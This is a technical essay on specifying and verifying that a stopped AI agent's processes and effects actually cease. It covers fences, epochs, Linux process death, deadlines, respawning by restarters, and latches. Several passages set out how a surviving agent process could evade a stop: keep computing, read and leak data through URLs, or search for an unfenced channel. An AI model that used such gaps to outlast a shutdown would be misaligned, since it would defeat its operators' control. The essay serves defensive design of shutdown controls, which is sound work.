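The middle verdict is sometimes the only correct one. Suppose a remote service has no fence and no way to list its pending work. Two executions can then look identical from outside even though a late effect is still possible in only one of them. An observer must give the same verdict for both, so a definite verdict will be wrong about one. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer limited to this evidence can be both sound (never certifying a stop falsely) and complete (always certifying a true one).

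#### Which assumptions serve safety

They list eleven assumptions, A1 to A11, and separate those needed for a certificate to be correct from those needed only to guarantee that one eventually arrives.

| | Assumption in short | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The issuer checks the epoch whenever anyone grants or enlarges authority | safety |
| A2 | Nobody can forge the records | safety |
| A3 | The cut is one durable step, and a retired epoch never returns | safety |
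| A4 | All work carries a complete record of the authority it uses | safety |
| A5 | Each sink's fence refuses every later old-epoch effect, and the sink accounts for earlier ones | safety |
| A6 | The frozen list includes every service, sink and channel that old work can reach | safety |
| A7 | Each message has one sending record and one final outcome | safety |
| A8 | Moving work to another authority is one indivisible step | safety |
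| A9 | A crash never undoes a cut, a fence or a final outcome | safety |
| A10 | Every fence is eventually installed, and all missing evidence eventually arrives | liveness only |
| A11 | The old work is finite, every message is eventually settled, and enabled closing steps eventually happen | liveness only |

A5 and A6 together are equivalent to complete mediation for several services. They are probably the hardest to meet, because the operator must know every route to an effect and each provider must offer a real fence. A11 combines two conditions from the earlier proof of B: finite work and fairness of the steps that close it.

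If a provider disappears permanently, A10 fails, but A1 to A9 can still hold, so the system never issues a false certificate. This is a reasonable choice for a security record, but it may frustrate a person waiting for a machine to stop, because the screen could show "indeterminate" indefinitely.

#### The authors' own tests

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases and fixed the expected outcome of each. The cases include the trials with late effects, missing fences, messages in transit, and attempts to obtain a second certificate for the same stop. All 17 gave the expected outcome, and a separately written checker produced the same results. They then altered recorded runs in 44 ways that broke the rules, recomputing the digital fingerprints each time so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

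Zhu and Wang ran these tests on their own program, using their own checker. The tests used a local ledger, a local sink and harmless records in place of real effects, and contacted no outside provider. The results support the claim that the program follows its design. Zhu and Wang did not test whether a mail or payment company could supply the fences and receipts the design needs, and they state explicitly that they claim nothing about real providers.

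### What can survive behind a fence

A specification of this kind does not establish that the machine is idle. Khan writes that a tool may keep computing after the cancellation, and that only its effect is prevented. Zhu and Wang say that their certificate does not establish "global idleness, rollback, or business completion". A surviving process can therefore occupy a processor, hold memory and keep a file locked. The relay could satisfy every fence formula while slowing the machine for everyone else. If the purpose of the stop was to save computation, a fence on emails and payments does not achieve it.

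A stopped agent's surviving processes could also go on reading customer records, because SoundGate does not ordinarily check requests that only read data. Whether reading is harmless depends on where the information can go next. A request for a web page looks like a read, but its address can carry data to whoever runs the site. A specification that excludes reads from the set of effects is therefore sound only if none of them can send data out. When the kernel's network restrictions are in place, the tool can reach only the gate, so it cannot send data out this way either.

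A fence can stop a run halfway through an operation. Many card payments take two requests, one to reserve the money and one to collect it. If the run is stopped between them, the gate refuses the second request, and the customer's money stays reserved until someone releases it. Khan leaves such repairs to other systems and recommends treating each request as an effect with its own key. The repair also needs fresh authority, because the fence would refuse a request from the stopped run.

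The most serious risk is that a surviving process finds an unfenced channel. Khan excludes tools that gain extra privileges or exploit a kernel flaw, and Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot bypass their monitor or compromise the machine it runs on. Unlike a terminated process, a surviving one can search for such a gap for as long as it runs.

These limits are a reason to use both methods, with the fence first. Installing a fence changes a few known places, and afterwards the supervisor can find and kill processes less urgently, since any it has not yet reached can do little damage. The kills reduce the time in which a surviving process could use a sink missing from the list, and the fence blocks requests to every listed sink from any process the supervisor missed. The specification for such a system contains the fence formula, stopped ⇝ fenced, and B with the author's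 chosen scope.

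## When a process counts as dead, and by what deadline

B does not define "terminated". The definitions of Live in the earlier sections start from alive, the set of processes that have not terminated, and the Kill action removes a process from Live in one step. On a real machine, a process dies in stages, and the last stage may come microseconds or hours after the signal. The specification's author has to choose the stage at which a process leaves Live and decide whether the process must reach that stage by a fixed time.

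### Stages of death on Linux

Suppose the supervisor sends SIGKILL to the helper.

| Stage | What has happened | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sent | The kernel has marked SIGKILL as pending | Everything, and the program may still be running |
| Signal acted on | The process has entered the kernel's exit code | Memory, open files and process-table entry, but the program's own code will not run again |
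| Exiting | The process is closing its files and freeing its memory | A shrinking share of these, and some use of the processor |
| Zombie | The parent can now collect the exit status | PID, exit status, usage figures and a slot in the process table |
| Reaped | The parent has collected the exit status | Normally nothing |

A killed process can take a while to exit because it has to free its own memory in kernel code. According to Corbet (2021), *Hastening process cleanup with process_mrelease()*, this is slow if the processor is busy or in a low-power state. After exiting, the process remains as a zombie so that its parent can retrieve its termination status, and the kernel keeps the zombie's entry until the parent does so with a wait call (Linux man-pages, *wait(2)*). The first process on the system automatically collects any orphaned zombie passed to it.

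One event has no fixed place in the table. The final context switch is the moment when the processor leaves a dying process for the last time, and Heo pointed out in October 2025 that the kernel may release the process's entry before or after it. A reaped process can therefore still be using the processor for a moment. A single variable with five values cannot represent this, so a model needs three separate facts about each process:

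```
Runs    ≜ {p ∈ Proc : code[p]}     p may still execute its own program
Works   ≜ {p ∈ Proc : sched[p]}    the kernel may still schedule p
Listed  ≜ {p ∈ Proc : entry[p]}    p has an entry in the process table
```

Every process in Runs is also in Works and Listed. An ordinary zombie is in Listed but not in Works. If a parent reaps a child process before the child's final switch, the child is in Works but not in Listed.

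Any of these sets could define alive. Runs is nearly enough for a fence, because a process that cannot execute its program cannot make new requests, though data it has already handed to the kernel may still reach the disk. Someone who wants the memory back needs Works. Listed matters when process-table slots are running out, because nobody can create a process once the table is full. But with Listed, a parent that never collects its children could keep B false forever, even when nothing is running. Works seems the best choice for a stop command, and the rest of this section uses it.

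A process listed as a zombie may still be running code, because its first thread can exit while the others continue. Heo corrected cgroup.procs, the kernel's list of a group's processes, because it left out such processes and could be empty while threads were still running. So code[p] has to stay true until the last thread of p can no longer execute.

### Uninterruptible sleep

A process can stay in the first stage indefinitely. In uninterruptible sleep, which process listings show as "D", a process waits inside the kernel and signals do not wake it. *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (Down, 2024) describes an administrator who has to stop an old container before starting a new version, but can't because some of the container's processes are stuck.

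In *Unkillable processes* (1996), an exchange on a mailing list for NetBSD, another Unix-like system, someone asked why any process should be able to survive SIGKILL. The reply was that a process waiting for fast input or output has usually locked something in the kernel, such as a disk buffer. If the kernel removed the process immediately, the buffer would stay locked and nothing else could use it.

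Linux 2.6.25 added a sleep state, described in *TASK_KILLABLE*, that only fatal signals can interrupt. *Uninterruptible Sleep* gives the example that a user can now kill a process stuck on a network file system. But not every system call uses this state, so unkillable processes are still possible.

The Kill action must therefore be split in two. Let pending be the set of processes with a SIGKILL waiting, and let blocked be the set of processes in uninterruptible sleep.

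```
Signal(p) ≜ ∧ stopped
            ∧ p ∈ Live
            ∧ pending' = pending ∪ {p}
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, Live, blocked⟩

Die(p)    ≜ ∧ p ∈ pending ∩ Live
            ∧ p ∉ blocked
            ∧ Live' = Live \ {p}
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, pending, blocked⟩
```

The supervisor controls Signal but not Die. Weak fairness of Die(p) is not enough, because a process may wake and then sleep again on another disk request before it gets as far as exiting. Strong fairness is enough if every wait eventually ends:

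```
∀p ∈ Proc : (p ∈ blocked) ⇝ (p ∉ blocked)
```

This is an assumption about disks, drivers and the kernel, and no supervisor can enforce it. If it fails for one process in Live, B is false.

The kernel can free some of a stuck process's resources before the process exits. Corbet reports that in 2015 the kernel gained a separate thread that reclaims memory from processes killed in a memory shortage, even if they cannot exit yet. The system call process_mrelease, which he describes as a proposal, lets an ordinary supervisor do the same to a process it has killed. The process may then have lost most of its memory and still be in Works.

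### The line that kernel maintainers drew in 2026

Linux 6.19 changed when a dying process leaves its control group. Earlier versions removed the process during its exit. Starting with 6.19, the kernel removed it only after its final context switch, because the kernel must not shut down a group's resource accounting while a process in the group is still doing kernel work. In the terms above, group membership now matched Works.

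This caused a problem for systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux machines. Siewior (2026), in *Don't expose dead tasks in cgroup*, explains that systemd could reap a process, find its PID still in cgroup.procs, and then wait for it to exit until a timeout ran out. systemd relied on reaped processes being gone from the list, but the list still contained processes on their way to the final switch. Siewior's fix hid exiting processes from the list.

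Because of the fix, a group could now have an empty cgroup.procs while its populated value was still 1, and the kernel then refused to delete the group. In March 2026 Heo made deletion wait for the dying processes to leave, and expected the wait to be brief. When Siewior shut down a test machine with this patch, systemd hung in uninterruptible sleep during the new wait.

A later commit corrected the condition for the wait, but a deadlock remained. stack.watch's *CVE-2026-46223* (2026), which reproduces the message of the final fix, describes it. The first process on the system sends the kernel a request to delete a group, then sleeps until some dying processes have gone. Those processes cannot go until the first process reaps them, and it is asleep. The assumption that every wait ends was false here because of a kernel bug, even though the hardware may have been working perfectly.

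The final fix dropped the wait and kept two definitions of an empty group. According to a comment in the code, which Torvalds merged in *Merge tag 'cgroup-for-7.1-rc2-fixes'*, programs must be able to delete a group as soon as its cgroup.procs is empty, but the kernel must keep the group's accounting until the last process has made its final switch, because a hidden process "can still schedule, allocate, and consume resources" before then.

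In 2020, Koutný's *Iterate tasks that did not finish do_exit()* had made the opposite choice, addressing much the same mismatch by keeping exiting processes on the list. Neither choice is wrong, since a program that restarts a service and a kernel that accounts for memory need "empty" to mean different things. Anyone writing a supervisor should know which meaning it relies on. An empty cgroup.procs means that no process in the group can run its own code again, while populated = 0 means that they have all stopped using the processor too. populated therefore matches the choice of Works.

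### When a process number comes back

Suppose the helper has PID 412. The supervisor kills it, its parent reaps it, and a day later the kernel assigns 412 to a colleague's text editor. The statement "process 412 is dead" becomes false, even though the helper is still dead. If the supervisor retries the kill to be safe, it will terminate the editor.

The property that fails is stability, which means that once a condition is true it stays true:

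```
∀p ∈ Proc : □(p ∉ alive ∧ born[p]  ⇒  □(p ∉ alive))
```

Here born[p] is true once p has existed. The formula holds if the members of Proc are processes, but not if they are PIDs, which can be reused. A zombie keeps its PID, so a parent can safely signal a child it has not yet reaped. If any other program signals the child, the parent's next wait call may free the PID before the signal is sent.

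A PID paired with a start time is a stable identifier that works well for keeping records, but it is less suited to killing processes. A supervisor must look up the start time and then send the signal to the PID alone, which may be reassigned in between. A PID file descriptor, or pidfd, avoids this gap because it refers to one particular process. A program can signal a process through its pidfd, and since Linux 5.4 a parent can also wait for a child through one, according to the Linux man-pages.

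Some process-list entries have no valid PID. In November 2025 Heo fixed a case in which a process had lost its PID but was not yet dead, so cgroup.procs could show it as 0. Killing PID 0 kills every process in the caller's process group, so a supervisor that signalled each entry in the list could have killed itself.

A generation number serves the same purpose as a start time but does not depend on a clock. *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) uses one in a system for running actors, which are small independent tasks that exchange messages. In an earlier version of the system, a newly started actor had the same identity as the one before it. A late report of the old actor's death could therefore make the supervisor mark the new one as dead while it was still running, which is the opposite of the text-editor mistake. Now each time an actor starts, it gets the next value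 of a counter that only goes up, and the supervisor ignores death reports with an old value.

### A clock in the specification

With "dead" defined, B means that Live will be empty at some time after the stop, and no log can refute that. If B includes a deadline, a log can refute it by showing that Live was not empty when the deadline passed. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response "eventually" is a classic liveness property, but a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety.

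TLA+ needs no new operators for this. Lamport (2005), in *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, represents the time by an ordinary variable, now, and its passage by an action, Tick. The action that accepts the stop can then record the time in a history variable:

```
Stop ≜ ∧ ¬stopped
       ∧ stopped'  = TRUE
       ∧ stopTime' = now
       ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨now, Live, pending, blocked⟩

Tick ≜ ∧ now' = now + 1
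       ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, stopTime, Live, pending, blocked⟩

(E)  □(stopped ∧ now > stopTime + T  ⇒  Live = ∅)
```

Every action except Tick leaves now unchanged, so time passes only in Tick steps. If one Tick is a second and T is 5, a state with now = stopTime + 6 and the helper in Live violates E, and no later step can undo the violation. With one-second Ticks, a process that dies 5.4 seconds after the stop may be counted as meeting the deadline. Lamport's method also allows Tick to add any positive real number, which removes the rounding but makes the model harder to check.

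A clock that increases forever gives a model infinitely many states. One user in the discussion *How to approach modelling time?* caps the clock at 8 during checking. For E, it is enough to count the seconds since the stop up to T + 1 and then hold the counter there, because all later times are equivalent.

#### How a model can meet its deadline by stopping time

E does not make anybody hurry. Unless the model limits how long the steps may take, Tick can occur six times in a row after the stop and E is false. Lamport imposes such limits by adding conditions to Tick, so that time cannot pass a deadline until the required step has occurred. A careless author might add this one:

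```
stopped ∧ Live ≠ ∅  ⇒  now < stopTime + T
```

Suppose the stop arrives while the helper is waiting for a disk that will never respond. Die(helper) is never enabled, so Live stays non-empty and Tick can never take the clock past stopTime + 5. E is true of this run, even though the helper never dies, because the model stops the clock and so no state has a later time.

In *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) admit that a program that meets its deadlines by holding back time is "an apparent absurdity", but reply that a formula describes what happens, not how to make it happen. It is sensible to specify that a required step occurs before the clock reaches 5 if the system can take that step. If it cannot, the specification is what they call Zeno, meaning that it can reach a state from which time must remain bounded.

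The test for this uses the formula NZ, which says that time passes every limit:

```
NZ  ≜  ∀t ∈ ℝ : ◇(now > t)
```

A specification is nonZeno if every finite run it allows can be extended to an infinite run in which NZ is true. This is the same condition as machine closure, with NZ in place of the fairness conditions. Adding NZ to a Zeno specification does not fix it. In the example, it would exclude every run in which someone presses stop while the helper is in an endless wait, so the specification would wrongly imply that a broken disk prevents people from pressing stop.

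The better method is to put the time limit on an action and not on the result. Abadi and Lamport define two kinds of timer for this. With a volatile timer of δ seconds, the action must occur if it has been enabled for δ seconds without a break. With a persistent timer, it must occur once it has been enabled for δ seconds in total. Suppose the supervisor signals the helper 1 second after the stop and Die(helper) has a limit of 4 seconds:

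| What the helper does | Latest death, volatile timer | Latest death, persistent timer |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters uninterruptible sleep | 5 s | 5 s |
| Sleeps uninterruptibly from 3 s to 6 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| Sleeps uninterruptibly from 3 s and never wakes | no limit | no limit |

In the second case, the helper has used 2 of its 4 seconds before it sleeps. The volatile timer starts again at 6 seconds, and the persistent timer resumes with 2 seconds left. This resembles the difference between weak and strong fairness, except that a persistent timer counts total time, not the number of occasions.

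In the last two cases the clock keeps running during the sleep, so the model allows runs that violate E. It should, because the real machine can miss the deadline in the same way. Abadi and Lamport prove that placing such limits on finitely many of the system's own actions gives a nonZeno specification if no action's minimum delay exceeds a maximum that applies at the same time.

They also show that, given NZ, a volatile timer on an action implies weak fairness of that action. If Die(helper) stayed enabled forever without occurring, its timer would stay fixed at some value that `now` could never pass, which contradicts NZ. Without NZ, E does not imply B, because the clock could stop at 3 seconds with the helper still alive, making E true and B false. If time keeps advancing, E implies both B and C, since Live is then empty at every moment from some point on.

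### Two meanings of "within five seconds"

"Everything must be gone within five seconds" can mean that Live is empty at some moment in the first five seconds, or that it is empty at every moment after them. E has the second meaning. To express the first, let emptied be a history variable that becomes true when Live is first empty after the stop, and then stays true:

```
(Once)  □(stopped ∧ now > stopTime + T  ⇒  emptied)
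```

The table shows the results of both formulas with T = 5. In two of the runs, a service outside the agent's control group starts the new helper inside that group.

| Seconds after the stop | Once | E |
|---|---|---|
| The helper dies at 3 and nothing follows | true | true |
| The helper dies at 3, and a new helper runs from 8 to 9 | true | false |
| The helper dies at 3, and a new helper runs from 4 to 5 | true | true |
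| The helper sleeps uninterruptibly and dies at 7 | false | false |

E implies Once. If Live is empty when the clock first passes 5 seconds, it was already empty just before, because Tick does not change Live. The converse is false, because the second run satisfies Once but not E. In that run, Once is permanently satisfied after 3 seconds, so a process spawned later could run indefinitely without violating it. E also allows later processes, but only if they are out of Live by the deadline.

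The two formulas also differ in what a log can show. For a given stop, five seconds of complete records are enough to show whether Once holds. Records can refute E at any time but, as with a fence, never confirm it, so an auditor also needs an argument that nothing can enter Live later. The records must be complete in both cases, because a supervisor that checks the group once a second can miss a process that runs for a tenth of a second.

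All four runs satisfy B, including the last, in which the person who pressed stop waited two seconds too long.

### Choosing between a deadline and "eventually"

The main advantage of a deadline is that someone can detect when the system misses it. A tester can press stop a thousand times under heavy load and look for a process that is still alive at 5.1 seconds. A contract can specify the figure. Someone watching the screen knows when to stop waiting and cut the power. None of this is possible with B, because B allows any delay.

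But the value chosen for T may be wrong. According to the message of the Linux kernel *mm* commit that introduced process_mrelease, the time a process takes to free its memory after SIGKILL depends on the process's state and the size and speed of the processor core it is running on. A thousand successful tests on a fast server are little evidence that a process will meet the deadline on a phone in power-saving mode, and no evidence that it will do so when a disk fails next year. Uninterruptible sleep has no general upper limit, so no value of T is safe for every process on every machine.

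An eventual guarantee needs weaker assumptions. The proof of B requires that each wait ends and that an action which keeps becoming possible is eventually taken, but it sets no time limit on either. It therefore still holds after a hardware change that would make a five-second limit false. In the discussion *TLC and RealTime* (2016), Lamport remarks that engineers often think they need real time only because their system uses timeouts, and that he has never had occasion to write a practical real-time specification himself. An author can often model a timeout as a step that may occur at any moment, and B then holds however long the timeout is.

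An engineer who needs a deadline should still prove B first. If B is false in the model without a clock, E is false for every value of T, as long as time keeps advancing. If B is true, the engineer can set a time limit for each step in the proof and add up the limits, as with the 1 second for the signal and the 4 seconds for the death. The sum is only as reliable as the limits, but it shows which of them to measure.

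### A grace period followed by force

Uwejan and Dogdu's redesign, published in October 2026, sets a deadline but does not guarantee that every process will be dead when it expires. It follows Erlang, a programming language whose OTP library popularized supervisors, which are processes that start, stop and restart others. If one of these child processes does not shut down in the time allowed, the supervisor sends it a kill signal that it cannot catch.

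ANON is a new runtime for Rust programs whose tasks share the processor cooperatively, meaning each task runs until it yields. When a supervisor is killed, each child receives a kill signal and handles it after finishing its current message. The child can then clean up and pass the signal to its own children. If it has not exited within a grace period, a background task called the reaper aborts it.

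The abort takes effect only where a task yields, so a child in an endless loop that never yields survives both the signal and the abort. Uwejan and Dogdu acknowledge this and say no runtime of this kind can do better. An operating system could still kill the whole program, but then none of its tasks could clean up. Uwejan and Dogdu also promise that a message handler, once begun, always completes, but that seems to hold only within the grace period, since an abort at a yield point could cut a slow handler short.

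In ANON, the call that terminates a child returns only when the child is completely gone and its name is free for reuse. An earlier version could report a child's death before releasing its name, and a replacement started in that interval failed because the name was still taken. This resembles the mismatch between systemd and the kernel, where processes counted as dead for one purpose while still present for another.

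Uwejan and Dogdu's evidence for the design is 241 passing tests, which cover 24 kinds of defect they had found in their own system and three others. For two of the defects, they restored the old code and confirmed that the tests failed. They did not measure delays, so the tests do not show how long termination takes in practice.

The same compromise can be written for a stop command. Let G be the grace period and forced the set of processes that the supervisor has tried to kill by force. If no process joins Live after the stop, the specification is:

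```
□(stopped ∧ now > stopTime + G  ⇒  Live ⊆ forced)
stopped ⇝ (Live = ∅)
□(reported ⇒ Live = ∅)
```

The deadline in the first line applies to the supervisor's own action, which it can take on time even if a disk has failed, provided it gets some processor time. The processes' deaths have no deadline, and the supervisor must wait for them before reporting that everything has stopped. With G = 5 and a helper stuck in uninterruptible sleep, the supervisor has sent SIGKILL by the fifth second but cannot yet make that report. It can show on the screen that the helper is overdue and has not responded to SIGKILL, which gives the operator a reason to check the disk or restart the machine.

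## Whether later respawning is excluded

The grace-period specification assumed that no process joins Live after the stop. Without that assumption, B can be true even if processes keep respawning. Suppose the supervisor kills the helper, and another program starts a new helper a tenth of a second later. The supervisor kills the new one at its next check, and the cycle repeats forever. B is true because Live is empty for a moment after each kill.

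Because stopped stays true, B applies in every state after the stop. It therefore requires Live to be empty infinitely often, but allows any processes to run in between. If stopped were true only at the instant of the command, Live would have to be empty only once to satisfy B, and a process could start afterwards and run forever.

Two formulas rule this out:

```
(C)        stopped ⇝ □(Live = ∅)
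(Lasting)  □(reported ⇒ □(Live = ∅))
```

C requires that from some moment after the stop, Live is always empty. Lasting requires the same from the moment of any report. A system that withdraws its report just before a new process starts can satisfy D, but it violates Lasting, because the inner □ requires Live to be empty in every later state, whether or not the report is still displayed.

Neither C nor Lasting implies the other. A system that reports success after the first kill, restarts the helper once and then stays empty satisfies C but not Lasting. A system that never reports success satisfies Lasting even if it violates C. If a system satisfies both Lasting and stopped ⇝ reported, it also satisfies C.

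Lasting is the better formula to test because a log can refute it. It is a safety property, and a single in-scope process that appears after a report refutes it permanently. No log can refute C, which is a liveness property, because Live may still become empty for good even after a hundred restarts.

C also follows from B and a condition on single steps:

```
(Closed)   □[stopped ∧ Live = ∅  ⇒  Live' = ∅]_vars
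```

Under B, Live is empty at some moment after the stop, and under Closed it stays empty from then on. Closed is weaker than a ban on spawning because it allows a dying process to fork a clean-up program while Live is not yet empty. To establish Closed, an engineer has to know everything that can add a process to Live once it is empty.

### Idle nodes and messages in transit

Distributed termination detection is the closest solved problem. A message can wake an idle node (a computer in the network), just as a queued job can refill an empty system. The `terminated` predicate in Konnov and colleagues' model therefore requires that every node is idle and no message is pending.

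The model has three properties, in which termDetect is true once the system has announced termination. The name Live here comes from the model and is unrelated to the set Live.

```
Safe        ≜  □(termDetect ⇒ terminated)
Live        ≜  terminated ⇝ termDetect
Quiescence  ≜  □(terminated ⇒ □terminated)
```

Safe has the form of D. Suppose termDetect is true in some state. By Safe, terminated is true in that state, and by Quiescence it is then true in every later state. This proves:

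```
□(termDetect ⇒ □terminated)
```

If we replace termDetect with reported and terminated with Live = ∅, this becomes Lasting. A system therefore satisfies Lasting if its reports are true when it makes them and it cannot restart once Live is empty.

Quiescence refers to the whole future, but Konnov and colleagues reduce it to a condition on single steps, terminated ⇒ terminated'. Their model has four kinds of step. A node can become idle or send a message only if it is active, and it can receive a message only if one is pending, so none of these three steps is possible when terminated is true. The fourth, detection, changes neither the nodes nor the messages. Therefore, no step can make terminated false.

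The same argument works for the wide scope, in which Live contains both the processes and the pending jobs that the agent caused. Once the agent is dead, a new process or job can enter Live only if a process in Live forks or submits a job, or if a job in Live starts. If Live is empty, none of these can happen, so Closed is true. With the narrow scope, Live leaves out the queued job, and Closed fails as soon as the daemon starts it.

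The argument relies on the list of possible steps being complete. A service manager that restarts dead programs adds a step that can occur even when Live contains no process or job. Counting the manager's restart rule as a member of Live restores Closed. The rule then stays in Live after each restart, like a message that is still pending after the node has received it, so Live cannot become empty until someone removes the rule.

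### How Safra's algorithm accounts for messages

In the model, the detection step tests whether `terminated` is true. Real nodes cannot do this, because no node can see the whole network. Safra's algorithm gathers the information with a token, a control message that travels around the nodes in a ring. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) describes the algorithm as follows.

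Each node keeps a count of messages sent minus messages received since the token last left it. When the token arrives, the node waits until it is idle, adds its count to the token's total, resets its own count to zero and passes the token on. Every message adds one at its sender and subtracts one at its receiver, so the total should reach zero if no message is in transit.

A zero total is not enough, however. This run follows an example from the paper. At first only node 2 is active.

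| What happens | Counts at nodes 0, 1, 2 | Token's total |
|---|---|---|
| Node 2 sends message m to node 1 and becomes idle | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| The token leaves node 0 and passes through nodes 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| m arrives late and wakes node 1 | 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| Node 1 sends message n to node 0 and keeps working | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| n arrives and wakes node 0, which soon becomes idle again | −1, 0, 0 | 1 |
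| The token returns to node 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The total is now zero while node 1 is still working. It includes the sending of m and the receipt of n, which cancel out. It omits the receipt of m and the sending of n, because both happened at node 1 after the token had left.

Safra's remedy is to colour the nodes. A node that receives a message turns black, and a black node turns the token black for the rest of its round. Node 0 received n, so it treats the first round as inconclusive and sends out a new white token. The second round is inconclusive too, because m turned node 1 black. Each node turns white again when it passes the token on. If no node sends another message, the token returns from the third round white and with a total of zero, and node 0 announces termination. Fokkink and colleagues use a faster version in which each message carries a sequence number, so the receiver can tell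 whether the message overtook the token. In that version, node 1 announces termination during the second round.

Fokkink and colleagues prove the safety property that the system terminated at some point before the announcement. The system stays terminated after that point only because, in their model, only a message can wake an idle node. If a node could set a timer, become idle and wake when the timer expired, every count could be zero while the timer ran, and the announcement would come too early. Treating a timer as a message that the node sends to itself can avoid this problem.

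The algorithm also only observes a computation and never ends it, so a supervisor could use it to decide when to report but would still have to kill the processes and cancel the jobs.

### What refills the system in practice

Besides schedulers and timers, many machines run programs whose purpose is to replace processes that have died.

On Linux, systemd restarts a service according to its Restart setting. The systemd manual recommends the value on-failure for long-running services. Systemd then restarts the service, after 100 milliseconds by default, if it exits with an error, times out or dies from an unexpected signal. SIGKILL counts as unexpected, but SIGTERM, the usual request to exit, counts as a clean ending for most services and causes no restart. So a supervisor that sends SIGTERM and then SIGKILL after a grace period triggers a restart that would not have happened if the service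 had exited cleanly after SIGTERM. The kernel's cgroup.kill also sends SIGKILL, so it has the same effect. With the value always, systemd restarts the service after either signal.

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on clusters of machines, groups them into units called Pods. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes a controller of the same name that keeps a declared number of Pods running and replaces any that are deleted or terminate for any reason. Killing Pods individually therefore doesn't reduce their number for long. Deleting the ReplicaSet also deletes its Pods by default, but an option leaves them running without a controller. A higher-level object called a Deployment often manages the ReplicaSet, so an operator may have to delete the Deployment instead.

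Supervisors inside a program follow similar rules. *Supervisor behaviour*, in the documentation for Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine, lists three kinds of child process. The supervisor always restarts a permanent child, never restarts a temporary one, and restarts a transient one only if it ends abnormally. The Erlang documentation adds that the supervisor does not restart a temporary child even if it ended that child because a sibling died.

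Other children may be restarted long after someone has stopped them. Uwejan and Dogdu checked the source code of Erlang's supervisor and found that when it restarts a whole group, it includes members that had been terminated earlier. If an operator terminates one worker in such a group and a sibling crashes an hour later, the group restart can revive the worker without anyone asking for it. Uwejan and Dogdu kept this behaviour in their own runtime. A stop request to an actor there can only become more severe, but this does not prevent the supervisor from later starting a new instance.

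### A correct killer and a correct restarter

Suppose the agent has installed its helper as a systemd service with on-failure, and the scope includes whatever that service runs. A supervisor checks once a minute and sends SIGKILL to any process it finds in Live. Let enabled be true while the restart rule is in force. Each program has its own specification:

```
(Killer)     □(stopped ⇒ ∀p ∈ Live : ◇(p ∉ Live))
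(Restarter)  (enabled ∧ Live = ∅) ⇝ (Live ≠ ∅)
```

Killer is formula A. If the helper is the only process in Live, the run looks like this:

| Seconds after the stop | What happens | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supervisor kills the helper, h1 | ∅ |
| 0.1 | systemd starts h2 | {h2} |
| 60 | The supervisor kills h2 | ∅ |
| 60.1 | systemd starts h3 | {h3} |
| 120, 180, … | The supervisor kills each copy, and systemd starts the next | empty for a tenth of a second each minute |

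Both programs meet their specifications, and B is true, but C is false. If C were true, Live would be empty forever from some moment on. But enabled would still be true at that moment, so by Restarter, Live would have to become non-empty later, which is a contradiction. C and Restarter therefore cannot both be true of a run in which someone presses stop and the restart rule stays in force.

systemd limits how often a service may start within a given period. A supervisor that killed each copy immediately might reach this limit, and systemd would then stop restarting the service. C would be true, but only because Restarter had become false, so killing faster doesn't remove the conflict between them.

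The proper remedy is to stop the service with systemctl stop. According to the systemd manual, a service stopped this way does not restart, whatever its Restart setting. In the formulas, this command makes enabled false, so Restarter no longer requires anything. The general rule is to disable the restarter before killing the process, because otherwise a new copy can start between the two steps.

### Permanent bans and momentary stops

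People may agree that the helper should not come back after a tenth of a second but disagree about whether it should ever come back. C and Lasting make no exception for authorised work. Suppose an operator fixes the fault and restarts the build the next day. If the system has already reported success, the new processes violate Lasting as soon as they enter Live. C can still be true after one such build if Live later becomes empty for good, but it is false if operators keep starting new builds forever.

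How much a permanent ban on respawning restricts later use depends on its scope. If the scope is a single run with its own identity, the ban restricts little, because the next run gets a new identity. A PID namespace is similar, since it is unusable once its first process has died, but an engineer can make a new one. If the scope is a control group, a machine or an installed service, a permanent ban makes it useless after one stop. The advantage of a permanent ban is simplicity, since there is no reset that someone can misuse.

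Automatic restarts keep services available, which is the argument against any ban on respawning. Long-running services presumably die more often from faults than from decisions to stop them. Kubernetes recommends a ReplicaSet even for an application that needs only one Pod, because the controller replaces the Pod if its machine fails. If every dead service stayed down until a person intervened, many brief faults would become long outages.

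This is a good argument for restarting after a crash but not after a stop. However, a restarter often cannot tell the two apart. For example, systemd handles a SIGKILL from the supervisor like any other unexpected death. A system can also mistake a crash for a stop. In an early version of the runtime by Uwejan and Dogdu, a manual stop could arrive before the system had processed a notice that the same worker had crashed. The system then recorded the crash as a manual stop, and in one configuration it permanently deleted the specification of a worker that it should have been able to restart. A stop therefore needs its own record, which every restarter checks before it starts anything.

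### Latches and emergency stops

The simplest such record is a latch, a stop state that stays set until someone with authority resets it. Earlier sections assumed that nobody ever resets stopped. Now let Reset be an action that only an authorised person can take:

```
(Latch)    □[stopped ∧ ¬stopped'  ⇒  Reset]_vars
```

If Live is empty, Latch and Closed together keep it empty until the reset. Closed also restricts the Reset step itself. Since stopped is still true just before that step, Live must still be empty just after it. The reset can therefore allow a restart only in a later step.

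Emergency stops on machinery follow the same rule. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the stop command must remain in force until someone specifically overrides it. Disengaging the stop device must not restart the machine, only permit restarting. The stop control also has priority over the start controls. Where machines work together, the stop control must be able to stop all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous, which defines scope by danger rather than by descent or cause.

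The Regulation also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when power returns after an interruption. A software latch kept only in memory would fail the equivalent test, because a reboot would clear it, leaving no stop in force when the restarters run.

Resetting a latch can also restart the stopped work. Suppose systemd finds the latch set and waits. An operator resets it to run an unrelated task, and in the next step systemd starts the old helper. Latch and Closed are both true of this run, so neither property rules out the unwanted restart. The European Union's rules address this by separately requiring deliberate use of a control provided for the purpose to start a machine, including after a stoppage from any cause. Machines in automatic mode are an exception and may restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. The software equivalent would be to let restart rules handle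 crashes but require a person's decision after a stop.

### Epochs

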